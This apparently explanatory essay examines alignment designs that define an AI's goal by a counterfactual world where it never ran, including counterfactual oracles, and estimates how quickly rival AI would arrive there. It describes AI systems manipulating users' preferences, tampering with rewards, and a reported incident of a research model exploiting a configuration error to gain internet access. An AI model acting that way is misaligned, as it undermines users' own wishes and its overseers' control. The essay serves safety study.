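# Rival AI projects in the hypothetical world where one developer's AI was switched off

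## Defining an AI's goal by a world in which it never ran

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety often try to give a capable system a goal that nobody can write out in full, because people want too many things, with too many exceptions. Some designs therefore leave the goal unspecified and refer the AI to people who can specify it. In a few designs, those people live in a hypothetical world, and the AI is to do what they would have asked for if a chance event had kept it from ever running. The *focal AI* is the system whose goal is being defined. The *reference world* is the hypothetical world without that system, from which the designers derive the goal.

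The goal is defined by a world in which the AI never ran because an AI that serves requests can score well either by doing what people ask or by getting them to ask for something easier. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. If the assistant has been trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it scores higher by soothing her worries about health than by continuing to encourage her, and Alice ends up content with a bad diet. The paper also gives a toy model in which a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first such recommendation scores −100 by Bob's original tastes, but each later one scores +100 by his changed tastes, so the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him.

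That calculation involves an imaginary user, but there is some evidence for the worry. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites earlier research in which personalised systems shaped people's preferences over time rather than adapting to them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of the wishes it is meant to serve.

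### Three envelopes

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a reward written inside an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote there an hour ago, it can find out what the reward is but can't change it. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the reward that *would have been* in the envelope an hour from now had nobody turned the agent on, it can still put a message in, but the message is useless to it because it carries no information about what people would otherwise have written.

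The envelope from an hour ago is already safe from tampering, but it records only what people thought at the time. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the outset and then optimises for them. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them later. The hypothetical envelope lets people go on thinking for an hour, or for ten years, before anyone records their answer. The *reading date* is the moment in the reference world when that answer is recorded.

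### Uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues call a way of learning a goal *uninfluenceable* when the agent's actions do not affect what the goal turns out to be, though they may affect how soon the agent learns it.

The exact definition needs a few symbols. An environment $\mu$ is a full account of how the world responds to whatever the agent does. A history $h$ is a record of the agent's actions and observations. A reward function $R$ gives every complete history a score, and a learning process $\rho$ takes a history and returns probabilities over reward functions. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to environments, such that

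$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The history appears only in the last factor, as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The environment determines the goal, or at least the probability of each goal.

A weaker condition would be that the agent cannot shift the result *on average*. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why that is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two rewards. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning, so it makes the swap and then loses on purpose.

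Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by the method of the third envelope. The designers fix a default policy $\pi$, a rule of behaviour that nobody optimises. The plainest choice is "off", though others are possible. For each environment they then ask what would happen under $\pi$, and what goal the original learning process would return:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

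The formula takes every history that could unfold under the default policy, finds the goal that the learning process would draw from it, and weights that goal by the probability of the history. The agent's actual actions do not appear on the right-hand side. The agent then pursues the resulting goal in the actual world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a similar design that is easy to confuse with this one. Its agent does its *planning* in a deliberately altered model of the world, works out the best action there, and performs the same action in the actual world.

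An example shows how the incentive changes. Suppose the envelope will contain one of two requests. "Sort the archive" is easy and scores 10 when fulfilled. "Treat the disease" is hard, and the best the focal AI can manage scores 1. Working on the wrong request scores 0. The focal AI is uncertain about its environment. There is a 30% chance that people, left to themselves, would write "archive" and a 70% chance that they would write "disease". The focal AI can always talk them into writing "archive".

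Suppose the AI's goal is whatever people *will* write. If it leaves them alone and does as they ask, its expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. If it persuades them, it gets 10 for certain, so it chooses to persuade them.

Now let its goal be what they would have written with the focal AI off. In the first environment that is "archive" and in the second it is "disease", whatever the focal AI says to anyone. If it talks people round and sorts the archive, it is doing the right job in only 30% of cases and expects 3. If it leaves them alone, reads what they write and does that, it expects 3.7. Persuasion has gone from a gain of 6.3 to a loss of 0.7, because it spoils the focal AI's best evidence about its own goal. (Where chance settles the request within a single environment, as in a close vote, the formula returns a blend of the two goals, weighted by the odds.)

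Armstrong and colleagues also tested the construction on small learning agents. An agent on a grid of 4 by 3 squares could walk to some money, worth 10 points if its correct career was banking, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 point if its correct career was medicine. It lost 0.1 points with every step. It could learn which career was correct by asking its mother or its father, and until it asked, its goal was an even mix of the two careers. When both parents were certain to answer "doctor", the ordinary agent learned never to ask. It went straight to the money, which scored 4.9 by its mixed goal but −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. A second agent, whose goal was set by what the mother would say if asked, went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the ordinary agent asked its father,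 who was nearer. Scored by the mother's answer, it averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the agent with the counterfactual goal.

The scoring in these experiments assumes that the counterfactual goal is correct. The experiments measure how much is lost through influence under that assumption, but they do not test whether the mother's answer deserved to be trusted.

The safety property is also narrower than it may sound. In the archive example, the focal AI would give up as much as 0.7 points to learn what people would have written. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that every design of this sort leaves the agent with an incentive to gather information, which could lead to harmful behavior, such as forcefully interrogating its user. The agent must also be able to work out what would have happened in a world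 it never sees. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to estimate this if the goal is produced by stable causal mechanisms that work the same way in both worlds. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) notes that this is easy for an agent in a simulator, because the simulator can be reset and run again with one thing changed. Outside a simulator, the focal AI has to rely on its model of people.

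### The off-event

The phrase "had nobody turned it on" doesn't specify why nobody did, and the reason matters. The *off-event* is the chance event that, in the reference world, keeps the focal AI from running or from having any effect. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give an example in which the signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They wanted a baseline for measuring how much a running AI changes the world, but the same setup can also define a goal. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, lists other candidates, including a chaotic process and the recorded result of a past process that nobody has revealed yet. He requires only that the AI cannot tamper with the event.

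There are two ways to suppose that the wire failed. *Conditioning* keeps only the possible worlds in which a statement is true and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. *Intervention* stipulates one fact and leaves its causes unchanged. For example, a café might shut on 20 days out of 100, made up of all ten public holidays and ten ordinary days when the owner is ill. Somebody who learns that the café is shut today, and conditions on that, should put the chance of a holiday at one half and think it more likely that the bank next door is shut too. Somebody who asks what today would be like if a jammed lock had kept the café shut is intervening. The chance of a holiday stays at one in ten, because a jammed lock doesn't affect which days are holidays.

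A full counterfactual adds a step before the stipulation, which is to infer the hidden background from what actually happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes this method, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. After the background is inferred, one fact is replaced and the same mechanisms are run forward. For the focal AI, this would mean starting with the people and institutions as they actually were on launch day, blocking the signal, and predicting what people would then ask for.

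Designers who pick a good off-event hardly need to choose between conditioning and intervention. If nothing else in the world influences the noise in the gas or shares a cause with it, an observer who learns that the signal failed learns nothing about politics, the weather or the state of the laboratory. Conditioning therefore gives worlds just like those that intervention would produce. Armstrong and Levinstein use plain conditional probability for simplicity and mention the alternative in a footnote.

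A badly chosen event can spoil this definition in two ways. First, the event may have large effects of its own. If a war destroys the laboratory before the focal AI can run, the people whose wishes the AI is meant to serve will have lived through a war and may ask for quite different things. Intervening to set the event, rather than conditioning on it, doesn't help here, because a stipulated war would affect people in the same way. Second, a small event may have causes that make it evidence about the rest of the world. If the engineers lose their nerve and cancel the launch, conditioning on the cancellation favours worlds in which there was something to fear, and people in those worlds have had different experiences and may hold different views. The event should therefore be small, to limit its effects, and random and unconnected with the rest of the world, so that it isn't evidence about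 anything else.

The designers also have to name the specific event. Suppose the chance that the wire fails is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that a war stops the launch is 1 in 1,000. If the designers define the reference world loosely, as any world in which the focal AI never ran, then about ten out of every eleven such worlds contain the war. If they specify that the gas blocked the signal, the war keeps its ordinary odds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) instead considers conditioning on larger events, such as ruined chip factories or even nuclear war, because they would hold back other AI projects.

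The designers can in principle make the off-event as rare as they like, so that the focal AI will almost certainly run, because conditional probabilities do not depend on how likely the condition was. But Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if the signal failed, the staff would probably just try again, and the reference world would then contain the focal AI, delayed by a few minutes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related objection in a comment on Armstrong's 2015 post. He argued that if a button that should work 99.999999% of the time did nothing, the people around it would probably panic, and a goal defined by that world would depend on how people behave in a situation nobody expected. He preferred to condition on events that are reasonably likely.

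The forum post *humans get different counterfactuals* offers a remedy in which the signal must pass two gates. The first lets it through 99% of the time, and the second blocks it with a tiny probability ε. If the signal fails, the staff cannot tell which gate stopped it, but they should believe with probability of about 1 − 100ε (99.99% if ε is one in a million) that it was the first. A one-in-a-hundred failure does not make them doubt their picture of reality, and it is likely enough that they will have planned for it, perhaps by committing in advance not to retry. The focal AI's goal refers to the world where the second gate blocks the signal, but people in that world behave as if the first had. It is hard to see what the second gate adds to the definition of a goal, since the first already keeps the AI off one time in a hundred. Using the first gate alone as the off-event would come close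 to Christiano's advice.

### The counterfactual oracle

Much of the thinking about such events concerns oracles, which are AIs that can only answer questions. An oracle can still influence the world through what people do with its answers. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, while her investors can also see the answer. Whether the oracle announces 0.1 or 0.9, the number it announces becomes the true probability. Both answers would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle gives, and whatever does determine it also determines the startup's chance of success.

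A *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only when its answer was erased before anyone read it. In the version of Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the oracle gives an answer $o$ about some quantity $F$, such as a company's profit. With small probability an erasure event $E$ occurs. Nobody then sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of $F$ and scores the answer against it. If $E$ does not occur, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is

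$$I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if not, and $S$ is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for stating the expected value; $-(F-o)^2$ will do. The expected reward is $P(E)$ times the expected score given erasure. The factor $P(E)$ is the same for every answer, so it drops out of the choice however small it is, and the best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the answer. A message that tricks its readers earns nothing, because in the cases that pay there are no readers.

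Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was made public, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if its public forecast was 6. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the public ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if no one saw its forecast.

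Heitzig considers that second error serious. Once somebody has read the answer, the premise that nobody would read it is false, and if the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. He is criticising Scientist AI, a current research programme that aims to build systems that predict without pursuing anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that such a system could answer on the assumption that its output has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it at once. A later paper from the programme, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), emphasises training in which the effects of an answer never act as a reward.

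Heitzig's objection seems right for a founder who wants to know about her actual company. It has less force when applied to a goal, because the designers want the answer from the other world, where the focal AI has not influenced people's wishes. Part of the objection still applies, though. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a counterfactual goal may ignore a real correction from its users if they would not have made that correction in the reference world. If people learn something from living alongside the focal AI and change their minds for good reasons, the goal gives them no way to pass this on.

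Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that, after an erasure, nobody put the same question to a second oracle. If people did, the first oracle would be forecasting a world in which they had read the second one's answer, and isolating the first would be pointless. The rule works because one team owns both machines and can leave the second alone, but it can't stop another laboratory from using its own oracle. In the comments on *Contest*, a 2019 forum post that offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, one entrant proposed having it predict the best future posts on an AI safety forum, and someone replied by asking what would happen if some other AI had written a few of them.

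The definition of the goal leaves the same opening. The default policy $\pi$ switches off only one agent. Everything else belongs to the environment $\mu$, including every *rival AI*, meaning any advanced AI in the reference world other than the focal AI, whoever built it. In the example of the two requests, if another company's system in the reference world persuades people to write "archive" before the reading date, the formula returns "archive" in both environments. The focal AI sorts the archive and scores its 10 points without manipulating anybody, and its way of learning the goal still meets the definition of uninfluenceable. The 70% chance that people, left to themselves, would have asked for a treatment no longer affects the calculation.

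## How soon other advanced AI would appear in that world

Another company's system can influence people's answer only if it exists before the reading date. If the models already on sale in 2026 are advanced enough to count as rival AI, they are in the reference world from the start, because the off-event does not affect them. It is harder to estimate how long people there would wait for a system as capable as the focal AI, which may be the first of its kind. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests months rather than decades, at least if the off-event happens on launch day.

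### What a blocked signal leaves in place

If a failed wire stops the focal AI, the developer still has its staff, code and data centres. A promise never to switch that AI on again doesn't obviously stop the same people from building a different one. If they wanted an answer badly enough to build an oracle and didn't get one, they will probably build another oracle that works.

An important question is good evidence that people want an oracle's answer, so a counterfactual oracle would predict that, after an erasure, people build a second oracle and ask it instead. If the second has the same design, it has to allow for a third, and so on. The first oracle's answer then depends on whichever answer is stable along the whole chain.

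Developers also replace their systems quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, about ten weeks apart. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.3 Codex in February, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. Many of these were small improvements, and a system good enough to be the focal AI might take longer to replace. Still, a developer whose launch failed would probably already be training its next model.

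The other laboratories keep everything they had, including a lot of money and hardware. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. In the same quarter, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the specialised AI chips that Google designs. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, investors were expected to put $90 billion into Anthropic's share offering. A wire that fails in one laboratory doesn't affect these resources, and if the failure discouraged that laboratory, competitors could hire its staff and rent its chips.

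Published methods would also remain available. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, within seven months of its release and from limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Ho suggests that part of the reason may be a "four minute mile" effect, in which one success convinces others that it can be done. That effect would be absent if nobody had ever seen the switched-off AI working.

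### How far apart the developers are

The leading developers are sometimes so close together that removing one would hardly change when AI of that level appeared. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9. Both came out on 5 February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so the order of the three means very little. No developer has kept the lead for long. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index.

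The developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are behind the leaders. A downloaded model can't be recalled, so once one is good enough, many people in the reference world will have copies. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of three months, from October 2025, and later ones of six to seven months for hacking and about seven for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

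Government testers reached similar conclusions. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

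These figures probably flatter the followers. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests with results on private ones, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months might then be closer to eight. (Researchers who run private tests often use outside hosting services, and faults there may make open models look worse than they are.)

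Another problem is that most of these studies measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, while the reference world requires an estimate of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two differ when the leader is moving faster. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month and passed the follower's current score five months ago, so it is 10 points ahead. A follower that gains 1.25 points a month needs eight months, rather than five, to reach the leader's current score.

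scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out both figures after the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July. Looking backward, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Looking forward, the central estimates were that Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, would match Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its release, with a range for Z.ai of 6.6 to 12.5 months. The choice of test mattered as well: on the other index, which favours coding and agent tasks, the backward gap was only about a month and a half. Of all these numbers, the forward estimate comes closest to the delay that matters here, though it is an extrapolation from trend lines and rests on a converted score for Mythos Preview.

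The difference in ability that a few months makes depends on how fast AI is improving. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On that trend, a rival six months behind a model with a 27-hour horizon would manage tasks of 8 or 9 hours. A rival two doublings behind the focal AI would be about seven months behind it.

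METR's trend follows the best models from all developers, so it can't show how fast a follower would progress without the leader. The trend also depends on which tasks METR uses, as METR pointed out when it revised them in January. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that such charts greatly overstate what AI does in real research work. If Naam is right, and if a rival counts as advanced only when it can do messy real-world work, an advanced rival would take longer to appear than the trend suggests. But the same correction would apply to the AI that was switched off, so its lead over the others wouldn't necessarily be larger.

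### Coincidences and pauses

Every lag above comes from a world where the leader existed. Two kinds of event give slightly better evidence of what happens without it.

In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT can't be solved in less than exponential time. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The Claude model can't have learned the method from OpenAI's published proof, which came out ten days later. If either company had been absent that month, the other would still have produced the result at about the same time.

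That is good evidence about removing a developer late, but much weaker evidence about removing one early, because the two companies had spent years reading each other's papers and hiring from the same pool, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. It is also only one case, and people notice simultaneous results more than results that nobody else was close to.

The closest thing to an experiment is OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, which followed a September 2026 incident in which one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that this was 11 days after the pause began. Anthropic released Claude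 Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, during the pause, and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* gives those release dates and notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all just endorsed an essay calling for slower progress.

One developer stopped and at least one other carried on, even though their leaders said they wanted to slow down together. But the 11-day pause was too short to show much. Anthropic had presumably trained Sonnet 5.5 well before September, and rivals don't need to change their plans for a competitor that will be back within two weeks. OpenAI had also paused in August, halting some training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Neither pause removed anything the company had already published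 or sold. The pauses are evidence that rivals don't stop by default, but they don't show how rivals would fare on their own over several years.

### A constant rate of arrival

A simple model shows how much the reading date matters. Suppose that at the off-event no AI as capable as the focal AI exists, and that from then on there is a constant rate $r$, per year, at which one arrives. Divide the time $T$ until the reading date into $n$ short steps. The chance that nothing arrives in one step is about $1 - rT/n$, so the chance that nothing arrives in any of them is $(1 - rT/n)^n$. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

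$$P(\text{no rival by } T) = e^{-rT}.$$

The average wait is $1/r$ years. The table uses two illustrative rates. At $r = 2$, the average wait is six months, roughly in line with the measured lags. At $r = 0.05$, it is twenty years, which would probably require something like an effective treaty or a long chip shortage.

| Time until the reading date | Chance of no rival, r = 0.05 | Chance of no rival, r = 2 |
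|---|---|---|
| One hour | 99.999% | 99.98% |
| One year | 95% | 14% |
| Thirty years | 22% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |

If people fill in the envelope an hour after the wire fails, new rivals hardly matter at either rate, though systems that already existed at the off-event are still there. Over a year, whether new rivals matter depends almost entirely on $r$. Over thirty years, a rival is likely even at the low rate. A designer who wants people to have decades to think should therefore assume that advanced AI will be around for some of that time, and that it could change what people end up wanting.

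The rates at which independent sources produce AI add together, so the total should include the developer's own replacement systems. If competitors produce 2 systems a year and the developer produces one every ten weeks, or about 5 a year, the total is 7 a year, and the chance of getting through the first year without a rival falls from 14% to about 0.1%. This generously assumes that every new system is as good as the focal AI. If the developer made a binding promise not to build a replacement, the rate would return to 2 a year, because the promise would not bind its competitors.

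The constant rate is the weakest part of the model. It makes an arrival as likely on the first day as on a day a year later, but AI projects take time, and Ho uses three months as a rough length for a training run. If no rival could arrive in the first three months and the rate were 2 per year after that, the chance of none within the year would be 22% rather than 14%. If a competitor was already close to finishing, the model would instead overstate the chance of none.

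Nobody knows $r$, and it is a mistake to use one middling value. Suppose the high rate has a 90% chance of being right and the low rate has a 10% chance. The chance of no rival after thirty years is then about 0.1 × 22%, or 2.2%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that something holds every developer back for decades. Using the weighted average of the two rates, 1.8 a year, would give a chance far below one in a trillion.

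### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Developers behind the leader learn from it, so they should progress more slowly in a world without it. The most direct way to learn is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites a model with 32 billion parameters that was trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and scored 94.3% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored 83.9% on that test and 28.9% on a harder one where R1 scored 79.8%. Ho's tentative view is that distillation lets a laboratory get close to the leaders' general abilities with several times less computing power, but probably doesn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

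As a rough estimate, if losing the leader's outputs meant that a follower needed three times as much computing power, and its supply tripled every year (about the rate at which Epoch estimates OpenAI's spending on computing has grown), the loss would delay it by a year. That would be twice as long as a six-month lag.

The true figure is smaller for two reasons. First, the off-event removes only one teacher model. With three or more developers near the front, a laboratory that can't copy the focal AI can copy something almost as good, including the focal AI's own predecessors. Second, people who follow the field disagree about how much distillation explains. The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small amount to Kimi K3, and credits the model to good execution on known methods. scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for at least some of the Chinese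 laboratories' gains, but lists other possible causes, including that catching up is easier once the leaders have shown which direction works. Losing the leader would remove that help too, but only if no other leader remained.

A different objection is that one project might be so far ahead that nobody could replace it soon. This would happen if AI sped up AI research and the leader had the best AI for it. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to look for such an effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but stressed that this share is uncertain. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards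 Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when one counts Anthropic's unreleased models, so comparisons of public models can miss part of a lead.

A lead can grow quickly under these conditions. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, then doubles its pace for a year while the rival's pace stays the same. The developer makes 24 months' worth of progress and the rival makes 12, so the rival ends the year 18 months behind. If the focal AI came from such a project, the wait in the reference world would be 18 months, or less if the rival later sped up.

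There is little reason to think that only one company is speeding up. METR investigated only Anthropic, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. Anthropic had details that might help other developers go faster redacted from METR's report, which suggests that it thinks others could use them. METR also cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. A runaway lead is possible, and it is the best reason to use a rate well below 2, but it makes no difference for a reading date thirty years away unless the lead is also very long.

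Governments could lengthen the wait much more, because a rule can hold back all the developers at once. scaling01 suggests that legal uncertainty was already part of the reason the leading American companies held back their strongest models in the summer of 2026. It is less clear whether a slowdown would last. International Business Times points out that the companies' informal agreement has yet to be tested against the argument that an American pause gives the advantage to a Chinese laboratory.

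Switching off the focal AI also removes something governments would react to. The UK institute says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 led to international warnings about hacking because testers had seen what those models could do. If the focal AI never runs, nobody sees what it can do, and officials in the reference world may be less worried than those in the actual one. They might then wait to react until a rival AI alarms them, when it would already exist.

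### Removing the AI on launch day or years earlier

All this assumes that the off-event comes late. If it blocks the signal on launch day, rivals have already read the developer's papers, hired some of its former staff and trained on the outputs of its earlier models. They lack only what they would have learned from the focal AI itself. "Launch day" needs a definition, however, because it could mean the start of internal use or the public announcement. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Keeping a model off from the start of internal use also keeps its test scores from the public, while switching it off at the announcement may leave behind the results of six weeks of internal use, including whatever the staff built with it.

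Designers could instead place the off-event before the research spread, such as before the developer published its main ideas. Suppose rivals would match the focal AI six months after launch day if it were removed on that day. Two years before launch, they would still have 2.5 years of work left. If removing the developer at that point made their work take one and a half times as long, they would need 3.75 years and would match the focal AI 21 months after the original launch date. Removing the developer five years before launch would extend those 21 months to 3 years and 3 months. The slowdown factor is a guess, and it would be larger if the developer had been the only one with a crucial idea. Ho credits most of the big ideas, including scaling laws and reasoning models, to OpenAI and Google, so it would matter which company was missing.

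The extra delay might be worth having if the reading date is a year or two after launch, but it makalmost no difference if the date is thirty years after. It also conflicts with the design, which requires a small off-event, because a company's absence for five years changes much else. Its staff will have worked elsewhere, its investors will have funded other people, and its views on safety will have had no influence on the rest of the industry. Without the company, AI might arrive later and be built by less careful developers.

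## How rival AI, a race or a catastrophe would change the values found there

Designers choose a late reading date because they hope people will improve on their first answers. But people who spend those years alongside other companies' AI, or who live through a war, may come to want things the designers never had in mind. The objection has four premises:

1. A rival AI or a crisis arrives in the reference world before the reading date.
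2. It changes what people there say or want.
3. The changed values are not the ones the designers meant.
4. The focal AI pursues them anyway.

If the designers read the answer decades after the off-event, a rival AI, a race or a catastrophe will almost certainly have happened by then. The crisis doesn't have to involve AI. Between 2008 and 2022, Europe went through a financial crash, a pandemic and the start of a major war. The designers could avoid such events by reading the answer within an hour of the off-event, but people would then write much the same thing as on launch day, so the designers might as well ask them directly.

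The other premises depend on whether the people who answer are dead, have spent years taking advice from a machine, or are frightened.

### Nobody left to answer

Suppose the envelope is due after ten years, but in the sixth year of the reference world a rival AI escapes its developer's control and kills everyone. Nobody is left to fill in the envelope. In the actual world, the focal AI is running and people are waiting for it to act, but its goal depends on what was written in that envelope.

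The designers have to decide in advance how to treat histories in which nobody answered. They could ignore them and use only the answers from the other histories. That works if survival was mostly luck. But if people survived mainly where a harsh government had banned AI research, the focal AI will serve the wishes of people who lived under that government.

In practice the envelope would probably be a computer file, which a program could fill in without any people. Suppose there is a 5% chance that everyone dies and an office program, still running, completes every outstanding form with "keep the servers on". In the other 95% of cases, people ask for the disease to be treated. The focal AI can score only 1 on the treatment, as in the earlier example, but it could score 100 on the servers because they are easy to look after. The expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for looking after the servers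 and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the treatment, so the focal AI would look after the servers.

Both problems have fairly simple remedies. If the designers score every request from 0, for no progress, to 1, for the best the focal AI could do, the treatment wins by 0.95 to 0.05. They can also require evidence that a living person wrote the answer, and set a modest fallback goal in case nobody did. Detecting that a population has died is much easier than detecting that somebody has persuaded it.

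### Years of advice from another company's AI

Now suppose everyone survives and votes on the request. At the off-event, 70% want the treatment and 30% want the archive sorted. Most voters use an assistant made by a company that also sells archive software, and the assistant offers reasons for the archive slightly more readily. If it permanently wins over 7% of the remaining treatment supporters each year, their share falls to 65% after one year, 52% after four and 49% after five. The focal AI therefore works on the disease if the reading date is four years after the off-event, but sorts the archive if it is five years after.

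There is good evidence that a single conversation with an AI can change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. One month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the immediate effect. A small rival model can also be persuasive. The researchers had a second model pick the most persuasive of a small open model's possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

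*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its original size, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

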